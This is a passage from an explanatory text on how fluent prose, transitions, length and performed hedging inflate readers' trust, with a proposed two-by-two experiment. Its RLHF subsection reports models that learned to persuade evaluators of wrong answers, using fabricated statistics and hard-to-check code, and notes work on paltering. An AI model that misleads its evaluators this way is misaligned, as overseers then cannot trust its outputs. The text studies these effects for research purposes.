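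The same paper describes a parallel experiment in which 610 participants judged trivia statements, such as the claim that an aeroplane's black box is black. Wrong verdicts from the AI system changed people's beliefs substantially, but adding deceptive explanations had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to believe an AI system about trivia because little depends on it.

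Neither Kim's experiment nor Danry's varied the warrant alone. A direct test would give two groups the same grounds and conclusion and vary only the step between them. The experiments also didn't vary definitions, so the results don't show whether readers notice when a term changes meaning.

### Empty reasons at the copying machine

Researchers often explain results like these with an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which tested whether people respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small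 if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed (15 people) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) |
| Large favour | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They thought that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to a favour when it comes with a reason, until the request is demanding enough to make them think.

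Popular accounts often mention only the small favours. The statistician Andrew Gelman criticises this in a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), about a business book that presents "because" as a magic word. When he combined small and large favours, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one, so the content of the reason seems to matter.

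The groups were also tiny. For small favours, Gelman calculates that the empty reason's advantage of 33 percentage points had a standard error of 14, which puts it just past the usual threshold of two standard errors. The claim that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones rests on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19, which is below that threshold.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tried to repeat the finding in three experiments at copying machines, but found that people did attend to the content of reasons. They were less likely to agree when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Folkes changed some of the wording, so this was not an exact repetition. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is hard to dispute but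 much weaker than the popular version of the finding.

Danry and colleagues cite Folkes as extending Langer's research by showing that uninformative explanations influence consumers. But Folkes's abstract describes people at copying machines and concludes that they were thinking about what they heard. This mismatch suggests that citations in published work on misleading explanations also need checking.

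Even if the original result is right, the experiment is poor evidence about how readers judge an argument. Letting a stranger copy five pages is a very small favor, and people can agree to it without believing anything.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Studies in which people judge explanations directly offer a better comparison. In a 2008 study, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. Some explanations included an irrelevant statement about the brain. People without expertise in neuroscience found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included such a statement.

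The brain information is a ground that sounds accurate but lacks a warrant. Knowing that a mental process involves the frontal lobes doesn't explain why the process produces a particular mistake. The brain information also fails the counterexample test, because the statement about the frontal lobes could be true and the explanation still wrong.

This finding has held up better than the one about copying machines. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists three later studies with suitable control groups that confirmed it, including one that used the original materials. The same paper reports a new experiment with 322 people, in which participants also found longer explanations more satisfying. But in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested students in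 class and other people online, and the original finding did not fully hold up, according to a summary on the website The Field Guide.

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined the available research, 60 experiments from 28 publications. They found that adding neuroscience to an explanation had a small but clear average effect on how people rated it, though the effect varied considerably between studies. It was stronger for text than for brain images, when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience, and when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was rather than how convincing. People can enjoy an explanation more without being much more inclined to believe it, so a study that measures only satisfaction may exaggerate the danger that neuroscience will persuade them.

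Michael and colleagues (2013) found that adding a brain image to a scientific article had little or no influence on whether people agreed with its conclusion. They combined ten experiments of their own with data from an influential 2008 study, which had reported that brain images made such articles more credible.

### Evidence and style in model-written arguments

Arguments about what to do are more complex than explanations of facts. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) took political opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. They gave several language models an opinion and some evidence from news articles or Wikipedia, and asked for a counter-argument. They requested some counter-arguments in a style based on facts and references, and others in a style that engaged the reader with questions. The collection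 contains 32,000 counter-arguments.

The researchers then had 1,879 people rank arguments by GPT-3.5, the best of the models, against arguments people had written on the forum. Lower scores are better.

| | Facts and references | Questions to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 2.19 | 2.24 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 2.56 | 2.93 |

People preferred human arguments to GPT-3.5's in both the questioning and evidence-based styles. Verma and colleagues write in their abstract that people preferred the questioning style, but the averages they report show a preference for the evidence-based style, slight for human arguments and clearer for GPT-3.5's. The preference for human writing is now mainly of historical interest, since much more capable models have replaced GPT-3.5. The rankings measured which arguments people preferred, not whether the evidence supported them.

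In one example, a forum user proposed that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should sign a form accepting accountability if the child dies from medical complications. The evidence the researchers supplied included the fear that unvaccinated children put themselves and others at risk, which, if anything, favours the proposal. GPT-3.5's counter-argument, in the style meant to rely on facts and references, began with the objection that compulsory vaccination violates personal freedom. But the user had proposed accountability for parents who refuse, not compulsory vaccination. If you substitute the user's proposal for "compulsory vaccination", the objection needs a new argument.

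## Discounting polish, transitions and length

The quiz passage is easy to read. Its sentences are short and grammatical, and "confirms" and "Therefore" make each one seem to lead to the next. None of that is evidence for the recommendation. To judge the argument fairly, a reader has to work out how much of its appeal comes from the writing and discount it.

### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

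Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested a very simple version of this problem by varying only the colour of a sentence. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. Some statements appeared in red or blue, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often.

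The colour of a sentence has no bearing on whether its claim about geography is true, so it should have made no difference. The usual explanation is that when people don't notice what caused a feeling of ease, they take the feeling as a sign that the statement is true.

Researchers disagree about why statements that are easy to process seem true. Some think people mistake the ease for familiarity and feel they have seen the statement before. Others think people have learned from experience that true statements tend to be easier to process. If the second group is right, people who often read fluent but false text might gradually stop treating ease as a sign of truth.

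The effect of colour is small. In Reber and Schwarz's study, Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was only 0.13. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour had no effect.

Repetition matters more. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined experiments in which people rated trivia statements they had already seen. The average *d* was 0.49, or about 64% on the same scale. Some experiments compared ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, while others compared repeated statements with new ones.

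The effect of repetition is larger when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when every statement is repeated, so ease of reading seems to matter partly because some statements are easier than others. An AI-written report is usually smooth throughout, so its smoothness may matter less while someone is reading it than when they compare it with a clumsier text by a person.

A newer meta-analysis by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They did it partly out of concern that journals prefer positive results, which could have made earlier averages too high.

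These experiments used isolated statements, which participants often had no way to check. An argument also gives readers grounds and warrants to consider, so ease of processing may matter less. It could instead matter more if many small effects add up over a long text.

### Ease, familiarity and polish

Ease, familiarity and polish are different things, though people often treat them as one. Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the words, from the ease of working out what they mean. Familiarity comes from having met a claim before, in any wording. Polish is a property of the text, and a badly spelled message from a friend can be much easier to understand than a polished contract.

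Model-written text can also seem more professional and still be harder to read, at least according to standard formulas. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, collected 1,498 false claims from the first months of the pandemic, each with an article by professional fact-checkers. They then had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write articles about the same claims. The models' articles scored as harder to read on two formulas, one of which was the Flesch-Kincaid grade. It estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

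grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Raising the average from 1.5 to 1.7 syllables per word adds more than two grades. The formula doesn't measure organisation, so a clear article with long words can score worse than a muddled one with short words.

Zhou and colleagues asked 99 people to compare pairs of articles, one by a person and one by a model, without telling them that models had written any. About 62% preferred the model-written articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. Participants mentioned the structure, neutral tone and professional appearance. But the model-written articles made less use of evidence, according to the researchers' automatic measures.

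The comparison may have favoured the models. To keep the lengths similar, the researchers used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, although the average in the full collection was 765. The shortest professional fact-checks may also be the least thorough. The readability scores describe the full collection, so the model-written articles in these pairs may not have been harder to read than the human ones.

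People don't always trust a text more because they find it clearer. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, had 606 people read short texts on four topics, including malware and the US Senate. Each person read two Wikipedia introductions and two ChatGPT articles of similar length. Readers rated the ChatGPT texts as clearer and more engaging, but no more competent or trustworthy. The researchers had found no major errors in them, so equal trust was reasonable. The result doesn't show how people would have rated a clear text that was wrong.

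A pleasant tone can sometimes reduce over-trust rather than increase it. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot, and report that they were less susceptible to its false answers when it was polite.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's approval, usually through a reward model. If people tend to approve answers that look right, the model could learn to give answers that look right even when they are wrong.

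*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on reading questions and programming problems. For each reading question, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had been through RLHF.

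The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

| Task and source of reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, votes from a chatbot comparison site | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

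The models' answers were hardly more accurate after RLHF, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers to the programming problems.

Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to find out what RLHF had changed. Before RLHF, the model sometimes gave irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and their errors about cause and effect were harder to notice.

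One question was about open access, a system in which anyone can read research for free. The trained model wrongly answered that open access would bring publishers more money. It supported this with statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, about gains to the British and American economies. An evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics. Even real figures wouldn't have supported it, because a gain to a national economy isn't income for publishers.

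An output can be convincing without being easy to read. After RLHF, incorrect programs were more complicated and had fewer separately named parts. Evaluators couldn't easily follow them and relied on their own test cases, which the programs often passed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the training. The reward models scored arguments about a passage without access to the passage, so their scores could reflect only how plausible an argument sounded. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the language model received versions cut to about 480. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. This training gave the model little chance of learning to answer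 correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used votes from the chatbot comparison site. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original version it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the information missing from the original version, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations. The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either.

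These problems weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but matter less for what the experiment shows about readers. The evaluators had the full passage and still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue without knowing the answer. However, they had only three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes most people about 15 minutes to read.

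*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, which trains a model on human approval, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the same training led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Longer answers

Readers can also favor an answer because it is long. In the comparisons described earlier, both the public and researchers tended to vote for longer answers. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, covered in a later section, found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers. Wen and colleagues also mention a 2023 study in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on upvotes from the website StackExchange, and the model learned to write long answers of lower quality.

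A longer answer can deserve more trust if the extra sentences contain grounds. Suppose a model expands the quiz passage with two new sentences:

> Weekly quizzes are an increasingly important part of modern teaching. Their benefits extend well beyond the classroom.

These two sentences sound like support, but they are unsupported claims themselves. Adding them lowers the passage's citation recall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 5, so the longer version is less well supported.

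Adding "on a test the same day" to sentence 2 would also lengthen the passage, but it would tell the reader something about the evidence. To discount length, a reader can count the separate grounds in the table of claims. The expanded passage has the same two citations as the original, and one of them fails.

### What a transition claims

A transition is a word or phrase that signals how two statements are related. Some transitions only organise a text, as "next" does in a recipe, but transitions in an argument often add claims.

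| Transition | What it claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Therefore | The earlier statements support the next one. | Write out the warrant. |
| This confirms | Another finding agrees with the first. | Look up what the second source measured. |
| Because | One thing causes another, or is a reason to believe it. | Decide which is meant, then look for evidence of it. |
| Similarly | Two cases are alike in a way that matters. | Name what they have in common. |
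| However | The next statement counts against the previous one or limits it. | Ask whether both could be fully true. |

A transition such as "therefore" saves readers the trouble of working out how two claims are related. In a weak argument, it can also lead them to accept a relation they would have questioned if they had needed to find it themselves. A conspicuous transition might have the opposite effect by making readers notice that someone is trying to convince them. The experiments above can't show which effect is stronger, because the statements about cities had no transitions and the RLHF experiment changed whole arguments rather than only their transitions.

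Transitions are also a poor way to tell model-written arguments from human ones. Bakhshi checked 75 essays each by experts, non-experts and language models for endings that draw the argument together, typically with words such as "therefore", "thus" or "taken together". Such endings appeared in 67% of the experts' essays, 69% of the non-experts' and 76% of the models', and the differences could easily be due to chance. The three groups of essays also didn't differ significantly in how often they included premature claims that a matter was settled, for example with "it is clear that".

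### Genuine and performed uncertainty

Bakhshi was mainly interested in markers, the words that show how sure a writer is. A genuine marker ties a claim to evidence or limits how strongly the writer asserts it, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond". A performed marker sounds careful without identifying any source of doubt. For example, a writer might call a question "deeply nuanced" without explaining what makes it difficult, or write "It depends on how one defines causation" and offer no definition.

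The first two rows of the table show the average number of markers per 100 sentences. The third row is the first row divided by the second.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed markers | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers for each performed one | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Bakhshi's genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |

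The models used performed markers about twice as often as either group of people did. They also used more genuine markers than the non-experts did, so models sometimes express real uncertainty.

Bakhshi's ratio is harder to interpret than it looks. If *g* is the number of genuine markers per sentence and *p* the number of performed ones, it is

*g* / (*p* + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero, but it is much larger than typical values of *p* (around 0.1), so doubling the performed markers from 0.057 to 0.114 lowers the ratio by only about 5%. Bakhshi treats values below 1 as a sign that performed markers outweigh genuine ones, but the experts score only 0.267 even though they have five genuine markers for every performed one. The models rank between the two human groups on this ratio but last on the simple division in the third row.

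A second score, form-meaning divergence, also takes account of rhetorical devices, such as three parallel phrases in a row:

*rp* / (*g* + 1)

Here *r* is the number of devices per sentence. The score should be high when a text has much rhetoric and performed caution but few genuine markers. The models averaged 0.017, the non-experts 0.012 and the experts 0.009. The 1 in the denominator again has a large effect. All else equal, using genuine markers as often as the experts rather than as rarely as the non-experts would lower the score by only about 8%.

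Neither score measures how well the evidence supports an argument. "According to a 2019 trial" counts as a genuine marker even if nobody ran the trial. Both depend on labels from a language model, and Bakhshi didn't systematically compare those labels with human ones or test how the markers affect readers. The models wrote their essays under instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks these instructions reduced the models' performed caution, but they could also have encouraged it.

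The distinction is more useful to a reader than the scores. When a writer hedges, you can ask what the writer is unsure of and why. You can tell both from "Quizzes may help, but only one trial has compared them with rereading," but neither from "The relationship between quizzes and learning is complex," which would fit equally well in an argument against quizzes.

### How far readers are on their guard

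Readers can be skeptical of writing that sounds good. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) that people have ways of guarding against misinformation, because listening to others would otherwise do them more harm than good. People consider who is speaking and whether a message fits with what they already know. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much harder to fool than commonly thought.

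On this view, it was sensible to treat polish as a sign of care when writing well took effort. Suppose, for illustration, that careful human writers produce polished text 90% of the time and careless ones 45% of the time. Careful writers are then twice as likely to produce polished text, so a reader who doesn't know who wrote a text, and sees a 50% chance that its writer was careful, should raise that to 67% on seeing that it is polished. Magnus pointed out that chatbots weaken this sign.

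Now suppose that models write half of the careful texts and half of the careless ones, and that everything they write is polished. Polish then appears in 95% of careful texts and 72.5% of careless ones. The ratio between these rates falls to about 1.3, so polish should raise the reader's confidence that a text is careful only to 57%.

In this example, clumsy writing would be as strong a warning as before, because only people produce it, and careless people still produce more of it than careful ones. In practice, that inference can mislead too, because someone writing in a second language may have excellent evidence.

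Several findings favour Sperber and Mercier. Colour has only a tiny effect on judged truth, Huschens and colleagues' participants didn't trust clearer texts more, and the researchers who voted in SciArena marked down answers with irrelevant or contradicting citations. Other findings suggest that readers are easier to sway. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions. Ratings shifted when people also read a model's reasons for or against an answer, and the reasons could make implausible answers seem more plausible, even though people should find it relatively easy to rely on their own knowledge in matters of common sense.

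Good reasons ought to persuade people, so a change of mind isn't necessarily a failure of vigilance. A better test is how often people accept wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct. This share was especially high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave both the merits and the faults. People apparently judge answers better when the text itself gives them possible objections.

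Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests how both views could be right. Before the model went through RLHF, evaluators often caught its arguments changing sides or citing irrelevant evidence, which shows they were vigilant. After RLHF, its arguments had fewer of these obvious faults, and evaluators approved more wrong answers although they tried just as hard. People can only react to the faults they notice, and training on their approval rewards a model for avoiding those faults. To stay on guard, readers therefore need to look for faults that don't show in the prose.

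### A stripping test

One way to do this is to remove the prose that holds an argument together and see what is left:

1. Delete transitions, praise and general remarks about importance or complexity.
2. Write what remains as a list of short, plain statements.
3. Ask whether the last statement follows from the others.
4. Put a transition back only if you can write out the warrant or finding that justifies it.

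Words such as "not", "if", "only" and "may" have to stay, because deleting them would change the claims. Words that give the order of events also have to stay, since a change of order can suggest a different cause. If a deleted transition made a claim, that claim should go in the table from the second section so that it isn't lost.

After "confirms" and "Therefore" have gone, the quiz passage consists of four statements:

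- Durable learning is learning that survives a delay.
- In a trial of 120 pupils, those who took weekly quizzes scored 9 points higher than those who reread their notes.
- There is a second study, of adults.
- Schools should replace homework with weekly quizzes.

The third statement is the most revealing because it contains no result once "confirms the pattern" is removed. The passage never stated what the second study measured or found, and the word "confirms" hid this gap by suggesting a result like the first one. A reader can notice the gap before opening the source, which turned out to be a survey of study habits with no scores.

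The fourth statement doesn't follow from the other three, because only the fourth is about homework. The writer has to leave out "therefore" until they can supply the missing warrant about homework. They could restore "confirms" sooner by replacing the survey with a study that found the same result in adults.

A sound argument should survive the same treatment. Here is an invented one with its "therefore" removed:

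- Every pupil at the school takes a quiz on Fridays.
- Ana is a pupil at the school.
- Ana takes a quiz on Fridays.

The conclusion still follows, because it depends only on the first two statements. Most practical arguments leave some premises unstated, so a stripped version can look weak just because the writer left out something everyone knows. If you can supply the missing premise and a reasonable opponent would accept it, the argument passes.

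Readers can also use the test to compare two texts, such as a smooth answer from a model and a rough one from a colleague, by stripping the polish from both. Stripping only one would create a new bias. If the colleague's version reads "quiz kids beat rereading kids by 9, same-day test, nothing on homework", it contains more relevant information than the quiz passage.

In the first section, you scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported the quiz passage. You would probably score the four bare statements lower now, but you have since learned what the sources contain, so the drop wouldn't measure the effect of the transitions alone. For a cleaner comparison, one person could score the original passage and another the bare statements, both before seeing the sources.

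## Designing an experiment that isolates over-trust

The comparison from the end of the last section can't show that polished wording misleads readers in general. Suppose one group scores the original quiz passage, another scores the four bare statements, and the first group gives higher scores. The wording has raised their trust, and the extra trust is undeserved because the passage's evidence is poor. But polished wording might raise scores just as much for well-supported arguments, and people who had been too sceptical of those arguments would then be judging them more accurately.

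A rise in trust is over-trust only if it exceeds what the evidence justifies. If Kim and colleagues had tested sources only with correct answers, they would have found that sources raise trust but missed that sources also helped people catch errors. Explanations without sources, by contrast, raised people's confidence in their own final answers by similar amounts whether Theta was right (from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7) or wrong (from 4.92 to 5.47).

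To separate the effects of evidence and polish, a researcher has to vary them independently, because they often go together in existing texts. A good newspaper checks its facts and also edits its prose, so people who trust its articles more than forum posts could be responding to either.

### Support and polish in four combinations

The simplest design is a two-by-two. The researcher writes each argument in four versions: supported and plain, supported and polished, unsupported and plain, unsupported and polished. Each reader sees one version of each argument, chosen at random. Polish is then equally common among supported and unsupported arguments, so it gives readers no information about the evidence.

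| Effect of polish on supported arguments | Effect of polish on unsupported arguments | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Readers accept more | Readers accept more, by the same amount | Polish makes readers more accepting of everything |
| No change | Readers accept more | Polish hides weak evidence |
| Readers accept more | Readers accept fewer | Polish helps readers follow an argument and judge it |
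| No change | No change | Polish has no effect |

Even if polish has no effect, readers may still accept most of the unsupported arguments in both wordings. That would be over-trust with a cause other than polish.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues used a similar layout in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008) to study the effect of irrelevant neuroscience, and Väth and colleagues adapted it for an online study with 430 people. In one item, participants read that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view. The bad one only restated the finding. Each explanation also had a version with irrelevant information about brain scans and the frontal lobes, which Väth and colleagues put in its own sentence to keep the rest of the wording constant. An experiment on polish has to be stricter,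 because the polished version shouldn't add any information.

### Four versions of the quiz passage

The original quiz passage has several faults, so readers might reject it for any of them. For the experiment, it is better to write a simpler passage with a larger trial, a delayed test and only one fault. A plain, unsupported version could read:

> A trial had 2,400 pupils from 40 schools. Some had quizzes every week and some reread their notes. After six months they all did a test. The ones who had quizzes got 9 points more. So schools should stop giving homework and have weekly quizzes instead.

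The polished version makes the same claims:

> A trial followed 2,400 pupils at 40 schools. Some took weekly quizzes while others reread their notes. All the pupils sat a test six months later, and those who had taken quizzes scored 9 points higher. Schools should therefore replace homework with weekly quizzes.

The researcher turns either version into a supported one by changing "reread their notes" to "did their homework". The trial then makes the comparison the recommendation depends on. All four versions are 46 words long. They also reach the same conclusion, so readers' existing opinions about homework affect them all equally. The plain versions use "So" where the polished ones use "therefore", because leaving out the transition would remove a claim.

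Besides matching in length, a polished version should give no extra reasons and introduce no extra terms. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that name more causes or add an empty label for the thing explained.

A researcher who uses a language model to draft the passages should request the supported and unsupported versions in the same way. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, then used the same wording to ask why the wrong answer was correct. They also limited each reply to one paragraph of at most 180 words.

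### When a change of style changes the reasoning

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to vary persuasiveness alone. Half of its 320 online participants predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether American adults earned more than a certain amount. For each case, participants saw some facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o.

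Within each half, the researchers divided participants into four groups of 40. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request, a request for a persuasive style, or a request for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants followed the predictions more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none. The persuasive style had a similar effect that was not statistically significant, while the propaganda style had no clear effect. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

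The propaganda request changed the reasoning as well as the style. In one case, the neutral explanation predicted that a student would pass because the student had never failed a class, studied regularly and was rarely absent. The propaganda version added that going to a school close to home left more time for study, and called any doubt about the prediction "a baseless attack". If readers trusted this version less, the cause could be either its tone or its weaker reasons. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary persuasiveness alone, although they checked that the explanations were similar in length and reading level. A researcher can reduce the problem by deciding on the list of claims first and then changing only the wording.

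GPT-4o was right about roughly 68% of the students and 74% of the adults, but some of its wrong predictions may have been well supported. A student with a good record can still fail, so a participant who accepted a prediction that the student would pass may have judged the evidence well. An experiment on over-trust should therefore classify arguments by how well the evidence supports them, not by whether their conclusions are true.

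### Checking the passages first

Before the main experiment, several people who know the subject should independently score how well the evidence supports each conclusion, with plenty of time and access to the sources. They may also find problems that the writer missed. In the supported version of the quiz passage, for example, the pupils who took quizzes might also have done homework, in which case the trial would support adding quizzes to homework rather than replacing it. The writer could fix this by stating in all four versions that the quiz group had no homework.

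Polish can influence experts too. In Väth and colleagues' study, some experts with years of academic experience rated bad explanations that only repeated the finding 2 or 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. It is safer to have experts score a stripped list of claims, as in the last section, and then ask other experts to confirm that both wordings make those claims.

If the experts still disagree about a passage, the researcher can rewrite it or leave it out. If the researcher leaves out every disputed passage, the remaining ones will be unusually clear-cut, and readers will probably judge them more accurately than they judge ordinary arguments.

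A separate group of ordinary readers should then rate how professional each version sounds and how easy it is to read. The polished versions should score clearly higher for professionalism, and the gap should be about the same for supported and unsupported arguments. These readers should also answer a factual question, such as what the pupils who didn't take quizzes did instead. If many people who read the plain version get this wrong, the experiment would partly measure how well people understood the passage.

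### Asking readers clear questions

In the main experiment, readers need to know exactly what they are judging. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that even academics mix up the criteria for rating an answer. Their three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Round | Prompts | How evaluators responded |
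|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics | Scores from 1 to 5 on named criteria, with explanations |
| 2 | 7 about everyday problems, such as a delayed bus | Scores from 1 to 5 on questions about quality and satisfaction |
| 3 | 6 designed to mislead, for example by mentioning a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist | Yes-or-no reports of errors, with comments |

The abstract includes correctness, relevance and groundedness (whether sources back up the answer) among the criteria that evaluators often confused. But the paper's list of confusions doesn't show evaluators mistaking any of these three for another. For example, they confused correctness with depth, bias or consistency, and groundedness with depth.

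Evaluators also applied the same criterion differently. When they rated the relevance of an answer about a train journey, one gave the lowest score because the answer had no actual timetable. Another made a similar complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

The evaluators tended to favour long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators relied more on these surface cues as the tasks became denser. The study can't establish this, because the type of task, the rating form and the number of prompts all changed between rounds, and the researchers didn't count how often evaluators relied on the cues. A mistake in copying the citations also prevented the team from assessing them in the first round, which may be why evaluators seemed to pay more attention to references in the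 second.

A two-by-two experiment can avoid some of these problems by asking the same few questions throughout. Readers could separately rate how likely the conclusion is to be right and how well the evidence in the passage supports it. A practice example with a true but unsupported claim would show them the difference. To test whether denser tasks make readers rely more on polish, a researcher could randomly assign longer passages to some readers and change nothing else.

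### Who reads, and what they know

The choice of readers depends on whose judgement the researcher wants to understand. Novices are easier to recruit, and surface features may influence them more. In Väth and colleagues' online study, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But experts weren't significantly better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones. Experts may also already know whether a conclusion is true and answer from that knowledge rather than from the evidence in the passage, a problem that unfamiliar topics reduce.

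Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study to find unfamiliar questions, asking 50 people 32 factual questions and keeping 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Using unfamiliar questions encouraged participants to use Theta's answers, but the results may not apply to subjects that people know well.

The researcher also has to decide what to tell readers about who wrote the passages. Readers who believe a person wrote a passage have some reason to treat polish as a sign of care. Readers who are told nothing may guess that a model wrote the polished versions and a person wrote the plain ones. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trusted a text less when they knew AI had written it. The researcher can avoid these guesses by having a language model draft every passage and telling all readers so. To measure the effect of authorship itself, the researcher would assign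 the authorship label at random, separately from support and polish.

Readers should also be able to open any source that a passage cites. Without access to the sources, they can still notice that a trial compared quizzes with the wrong thing, but they can't discover that a citation is false. The software should record whether readers open the sources. Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one source for 22% to 28% of the answers that had them.

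### The task and its costs

Ratings are easy to collect and show how strongly a reader accepts an argument. But people don't always act on their ratings. The researchers who reported less trust in AI-written text, for example, didn't edit it more. In a more demanding task, each reader would decide whether a school should adopt the recommendation, and earn a bonus if the decision matched the experts' view of the evidence. The bonus gives readers a reason to be careful, but it may make them more careful than they usually are. Some studies collect a decision first and then a confidence rating.

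If each reader judges passages from all four combinations, the researcher can compare that person's responses with one another and needs fewer people. But readers who see plain and polished passages side by side may notice the difference and guess what the experiment is about. Giving some people only plain passages and others only polished ones avoids this, but takes more people because the groups may differ in how easily they trust. A compromise is to show each reader both supported and unsupported arguments, either all in plain wording or all in polished wording. Weisberg and colleagues similarly showed their novices and experts both good and bad explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it.

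A time limit makes the task more like hurried reading, but it can keep people from checking. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question if they had sources and 0.89 minutes if they didn't. A one-minute limit would probably have prevented some of them from using the sources. The researcher could record how long people take, or give a limit to a randomly chosen group of readers.

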